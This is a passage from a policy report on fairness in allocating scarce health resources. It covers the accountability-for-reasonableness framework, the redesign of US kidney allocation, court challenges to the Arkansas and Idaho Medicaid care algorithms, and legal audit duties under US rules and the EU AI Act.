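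The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a procedure for this situation, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued that a health service can establish a fair process more easily than it can get people to agree on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the four conditions of the framework:

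1. Relevance: the reasons for a decision must be ones that fair-minded people, who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
2. Publicity: anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it.
3. Appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can revise it when they hear a better argument.
4. Enforcement: a regulator or a voluntary body makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

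In the invented hospital, Ana's and Ben's supporters could argue for years about urgency and benefit, but the liver will stay usable for only hours. If the hospital has published its rule and reasons and heard objections, Ben's family can think the rule mistaken and still accept that the hospital had the right to apply it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial, which people can accept as legitimate even if they think the defendant did it.

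The usual objection is that a good procedure cannot make an unjust result just. In some cases a fair procedure is enough to make the result fair, as when a roulette wheel that nobody has tampered with lands on a number. A criminal trial is different because the defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the trial, so even a perfectly conducted one can convict an innocent person. If priority setting were like roulette, a committee that followed every step and then ranked patients by church attendance would have reached a fair result, which hardly anyone believes.

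A defender can reply that churchgoing fails the relevance condition, and that the procedure only chooses among acceptable options. This is a good reply, but it makes the framework depend on a value judgment about which reasons are relevant. The relevance condition is also loose. "She will die first" and "he will gain more years" both pass it, so one hospital could choose Ana, another could choose Ben, and both would meet all four conditions. Nothing in the conditions clearly stops a single hospital from favouring urgency at one time and benefit at another, as long as it publishes its reasons each time. The conditions also give patients a right to challenge a decision afterwards, but no seat on the committee that makes it.

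### How the American kidney rule changed

The revision of the American kidney rule came close to meeting the four conditions, and it took about ten years. The old rule relied mostly on waiting time. Some of the best kidneys went to people who had only a few years to live, while younger people often outlived kidneys from older donors and returned to the list for another. According to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, the federal regulation on organ allocation prompted a review, because it required policies to balance efficient use of organs with fair access. The network considered three plans:

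| Plan | How it would have allocated kidneys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant, debated until about 2009 | To the patients who would gain the most years | Dropped after patients and others called it unfair |
| Age matching, 2011 | The top fifth to the candidates likely to live longest, the rest to people within 15 years of the donor's age | Dropped after federal officials warned that it might be illegal |
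| Longevity matching, 2012 | The top fifth to the fifth of adults likely to live longest, the rest largely by waiting time | In force from December 2014 |

*Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) transcribes a panel discussion in which David Robinson, who wrote a book about the revision, described the first plan's reception. Hundreds of surgeons, nurses, data scientists, patients and donors met in Dallas in February 2007, where analysts showed them a chart of who would get kidneys under the plan. The share going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 percent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

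The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had run marathons, looked after himself and kept his kidneys working for decades. He argued that the plan would leave him worse off than if they had failed when he was young. Robinson adds that the plan would also have favoured people who had always had good medical care, because healthier patients gain more years of life from a transplant. Those people were more likely to be wealthy and White.

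The age-matching plan was meant to keep everyone's chance of a transplant about the same and change only which kidney each person got. It raised a problem under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which applies to programmes that receive federal money. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, explains the exception the final plan relied on. A programme may use age to approximate something that is impractical to measure directly, if it needs that measurement to operate normally or to achieve an aim written into a statute. The final plan uses age, time on dialysis, previous transplants and diabetes to estimate how long each adult would survive after a transplant. A federal official told the kidney committee that this use of age was not a concern, because age stood in for facts, such as heart disease, that the network's data lacked.

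The legal objection therefore moved age from the rule into a formula that the rule uses. A 60-year-old would have had a poor chance of getting one of the best kidneys under either version. Eidelson criticised the Act for testing only how well an age category serves a programme's goals. The Act does not address whether ranking people by age publicly treats older people as worth less, and Eidelson worried that the legal test would cut that debate short.

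The network's committee predicted that the final plan would add 8,380 years of life annually. The plan also changed when a patient's waiting time starts. Under the old rule, it started on the day a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people whose doctors had spotted the disease early. Since 2014 it has started when dialysis began, if that came first. *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* lists this among the rule's main changes, along with better access for patients of blood type B and for those whose antibodies rule out most donors.

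### What participation, forecasts and audits contributed

In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson groups the usual proposals for governing algorithms into public participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. The revision of the kidney allocation rules used all four.

Participation seems to have changed the outcome. Many of the experts wanted to maximise life-years but did not get their way, and Robinson says they were still angry about it years later. Robinson had expected officials to collect opinions the public already held, but found that participants influenced one another and formed and changed their opinions during the process. A questionnaire like the ones used to set organ weights would miss this, because each person answers it alone.

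Still, the people who took part were a haphazard sample. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patient group, and another activist heard about the process because his kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. Speakers had to be well enough to travel and able to pay for the trip. Robinson also recounts that the chief executive of the organisation that ran the network compared public participation to hanging a toddler's drawing on the wall, in an email that later became public. The fate of the life-years plan is evidence against that view, but if the warning from federal lawyers was enough by itself to end the age-matching plan, patients had no part in ending it.

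The forecast deserves more credit than it usually gets. Its chart showed that the harmless-sounding rule "maximise the years of life gained" would halve the number of kidneys going to people in their fifties. Neither Grawe nor most of the surgeons could have worked that out from the formula. Robinson argues that publishing code or data is not enough, and that somebody has to pay for plain summaries and graphs. Whoever draws the graphs then has a lot of power over the debate. In Dallas, the analysts broke the results down by age, and the argument became about age.

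Regular audits mattered most after the 2014 change. SRTR is separate from the organisation that operates the matching system, so it has less reason to hide a failure. Robinson used its published figures to show that transplant rates for candidates of different races moved closer together after the change. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* also reports that short-term studies found higher transplant rates among Black patients and other minorities.

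All these procedures focused on the formula, which ranks only people already on the list, but some of the largest inequalities arose elsewhere. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed 439,455 Black and White adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. About 20.5 percent of each group joined the list, but after statistical adjustment Black patients were 14 percent less likely to join. Hospitals decide whom to list, and regulators can close a transplant programme whose patients do badly. Robinson heard a surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." This pressure may discourage hospitals from listing riskier patients.

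Robinson found that the decade's debates and documents also scarcely mentioned geography, though a patient's chances depended heavily on which local zone they lived in. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts how a lawsuit finally raised the issue. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the border in New Jersey would go to a resident there, even one who was less ill. The network later replaced the zones with circles around the donor's hospital. Robinson observes that a court acting within days settled questions that ten years of consultation had not addressed.

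### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Disabled people in two other states went to court over formulas that had cut their care. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home a severely disabled person on a low income should receive from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The people who sued said it had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The harms they described included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and falling more often, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

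The plaintiffs won on a point of procedure. The state had announced a new set of rules in late 2015, but the plaintiffs said the announcement never mentioned the new formula. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on reducing their hours, because they faced irreparable harm and were likely to win. The trial judge later ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. The state responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. The judge held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling by five votes to two.

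The state could not hand the decision back to nurses either. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." Federal officials insisted on a standard method while a state court was barring the only one they had approved. Neither the officials nor the court was ruling on how many hours of help a person who cannot turn over in bed should get.

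The Idaho case involved a much closer examination of the formula. It concerned annual budgets, not hours, for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. An assessor recorded how much help each person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and software calculated the budget from the answers using a points rule with dollars in place of points. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for other items.

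*Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state built its budget software. The state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the remaining records had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software ultimately used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently counting from the records left after the first cull.) The state argued that 733 was enough for statistical purposes. The judge reasoned that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones, and one region was badly underrepresented.

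The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants, or several hundred people, too little. When staff could still reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed, but the state abolished these reviews. The 62 percent figure probably overstates the general error rate, since people with inadequate budgets were the most likely to ask for a review. The state had also never tested whether the tool was making arbitrary cuts. A manager testified that the state had intended to run regular tests but stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

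The judge ruled that the state had violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. Their benefits were a form of property, so the state could not take them away without a fair procedure, and it had taken them away arbitrarily by using an unreliable formula. The appeals system made this worse. To get more money, a participant had to show a risk to "health and safety", which no regulation defined. The state did not explain its refusals, and it would not allow the assessor's scoring booklet to be used at hearings because the publisher wanted it kept secret. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody paid the people who helped them appeal.

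The court ordered the state to define its standard, give reasons, let people use the booklet, find each person a competent helper, and work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. It criticized the tool for bad data and a lack of testing. The state seems to have fitted the dollar amounts to past Medicaid payments, since it had to discard records with incomplete payment totals. Payments can be a poor proxy for need, as the care-management software showed, but the judge did not base the ruling on that.

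### What the Idaho ruling achieved

The rulings did more to protect people than to improve the formula. An early injunction restored the Idaho plaintiffs' budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists gains from the later settlement, including a written health-and-safety standard, clearer notices and the right to copy one's own assessment. According to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the court approved this settlement in January 2017, and a new, constitutionally adequate budget tool was a key part of it.

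The state chose a different assessment, whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, reports that a judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The state asked the court to reconsider and lost again, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The court appointed an outside expert in 2024 to speed things up. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state had still not introduced a fair system by November 2025, more than nine years after the earlier ruling.

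The state's Medicaid division gives a different account. In a document published by the Idaho Legislature (2026), it says it was on course to start a new model in June 2022 until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. Both accounts may be true. A judge can throw out a formula quickly, but replacing it takes data, money and agreement about what disabled people need, which a court order doesn't provide.

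### Legal duties to check a rule

People who sue have usually been harmed already, so lawmakers have also required checks on rules before or during their use.

The American regulation on organ allocation, 42 CFR 121.8, goes furthest in requiring checks on whether a rule serves its purpose. It sets the aims described at the start of this report, such as the best use of organs and ranking by urgency, and requires the network to review its policies periodically. Each policy must have indicators that measure how well it meets the regulation's performance goals, and the network must estimate how much any proposed change would improve performance. An auditor can therefore check whether a policy serves its legal purpose as well as whether the software works. But the regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give urgency relative to best use, so a wide range of weights can comply. A forecast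 can also fail to cover what the change is meant to achieve, as happened with the 2025 revision of the lung score, when nobody could predict its effect on bypasses.

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and insurers that receive federal health money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper flowcharts that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

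The duty to search for such inputs works well for finding faults like the race term in the kidney-function formula, which anyone could find by reading the list of inputs. It works much less well for programs like the care-management software, which discriminated by race without using race as an input. The general ban would still apply to such a program, but somebody would first have to discover the discrimination. The rule does not require hospitals to justify a tool's target if they have no sign of discrimination.

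The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending ambulances are also high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, test accuracy and provide for human oversight.

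Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. They have to describe how they will use the system and for how long, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. An agency would therefore have to look beyond error rates and consider, for instance, what happens to a family that the system wrongly ranks low. But while the agency has to describe the system's intended purpose, it does not have to defend that purpose against alternatives. It also does not always have to consult the people affected, because, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, the Act encourages this only "where appropriate".

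The Act may not cover some priority rules at all. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A housing agency's software could fall outside the Act if it adds up points chosen by a committee, while a model trained on past cases would be more likely to be covered, even if the committee's points did more harm.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as benefits and emergency triage. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so a triage program that counts as a device may have until then.

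### Audits that take the goal for granted

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation." They call this bias laundering, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors measure how well the system meets that target. The public is then presented with the original choice as if it had official approval.

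The paper's main example is the care-management software that predicted cost. The paper overstates what a better target would have achieved, because the 46.5 percent Black share it cites comes from the simulation that used patients' actual illness. Its argument still holds, because an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed the software.

The example also shows that an audit's standard matters more than its timing. Obermeyer and colleagues began their audit years after the manufacturer had set the objective, and they found the fault because they compared the scores with the patients' illnesses, a measure the manufacturer had not chosen. Auditors can question a goal even at that stage if they bring an independent measure or a named norm. Starting earlier will not reveal the same fault if they borrow their standard from the designers. Early auditors do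 have more influence, because a formula is easier to change before hospitals have built their work around it.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add four questions to every important audit. Who defined the problem, and which alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contracts? Who benefits, and who bears the errors? Who can contest a decision and get it corrected in time? In Idaho, asking about control would have shown an auditor that disabled people could look at an assessor's scoring booklet but could not copy it or use it as evidence in an appeal, because of the publisher's copyright. Asking about errors would have shown that nobody had counted the inadequate budgets.

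They suggest that, without a new agency, public bodies could add the questions to the impact assessments they already have to write and to their contracts with suppliers. Those contracts could also guarantee access for independent testers and a way to switch supplier. Britain already asks public bodies to publish why they use an algorithm and who owns it. For Medicaid, the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) proposes nurse-led audits and impact statements with a role for the community, using powers that federal and state officials already have. It notes that civil-rights enforcement depends largely on individual complaints, but an algorithm's bias often shows up only in statistics that no single patient can see.

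These replies leave two difficulties. First, an agency can answer "Who defined the problem?" with the name of a committee and change nothing. Grawe's objection counted because the network had not yet adopted the plan and had to hear comments first. Second, auditors who judge a goal need some authority for their view, or they merely replace the committee's values with their own. They can reasonably report that a rule conflicts with a law or that its designers never considered an obvious alternative, but they should not decide whether four deaths are worth 150 miles of travel.

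### Whether required audits change rules

The best evidence that checks can get a rule corrected comes from lung allocation. OPTN has a legal duty to measure how its policies perform, and its first report on the 2023 lung score showed that the score harmed patients with type O blood. A correction took effect less than three months later. Conditions for a correction were unusually good, because the organisation that received the report could change the rule itself, the fault was a plain mistake that nobody wanted to defend, and the remedy did not change the official weights.

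Kidney allocation is a less encouraging example. The network's 2012 proposal disclosed that the index of kidney quality counted the donor's ethnicity. The public could comment, SRTR published regular analyses and the regulation required periodic review, yet the term stayed in the formula until October 2024, almost ten years after the new rule took effect. Secrecy cannot explain the delay, because everything an auditor needed was public. He and colleagues report that the original model was based on transplants between 1995 and 2005 and that the network finally refitted it with data from 2018 to 2021. They say the change was meant to improve accuracy and make distribution fairer, and they do not credit a required audit.

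A mandate can also produce very few audits. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year for bias by race and sex and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for these reports from 391 employers; they found 18. The law leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, so the paper does not conclude that the other 373 were breaking it. Hiring is a different problem from allocating organs or care, but an agency that can decide whether its own formula counts as AI under the European Act would have much the same freedom.

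These cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show how often a required audit changes a rule that would otherwise have stayed in place. Voluntary audits have sometimes had quick effects. The maker of the care-management software repeated the researchers' analysis and tested a new target with them, and Boston abolished its walk-zone priority within months of seeing the evidence. In Britain, a review of the liver score recommended a different target, but the old score was still used to rank patients after the review ended. Lawmakers could learn more by phasing in audit duties agency by agency, as Mexico phased in PROGRESA village by village, and counting how many formulas change in the agencies that start first.
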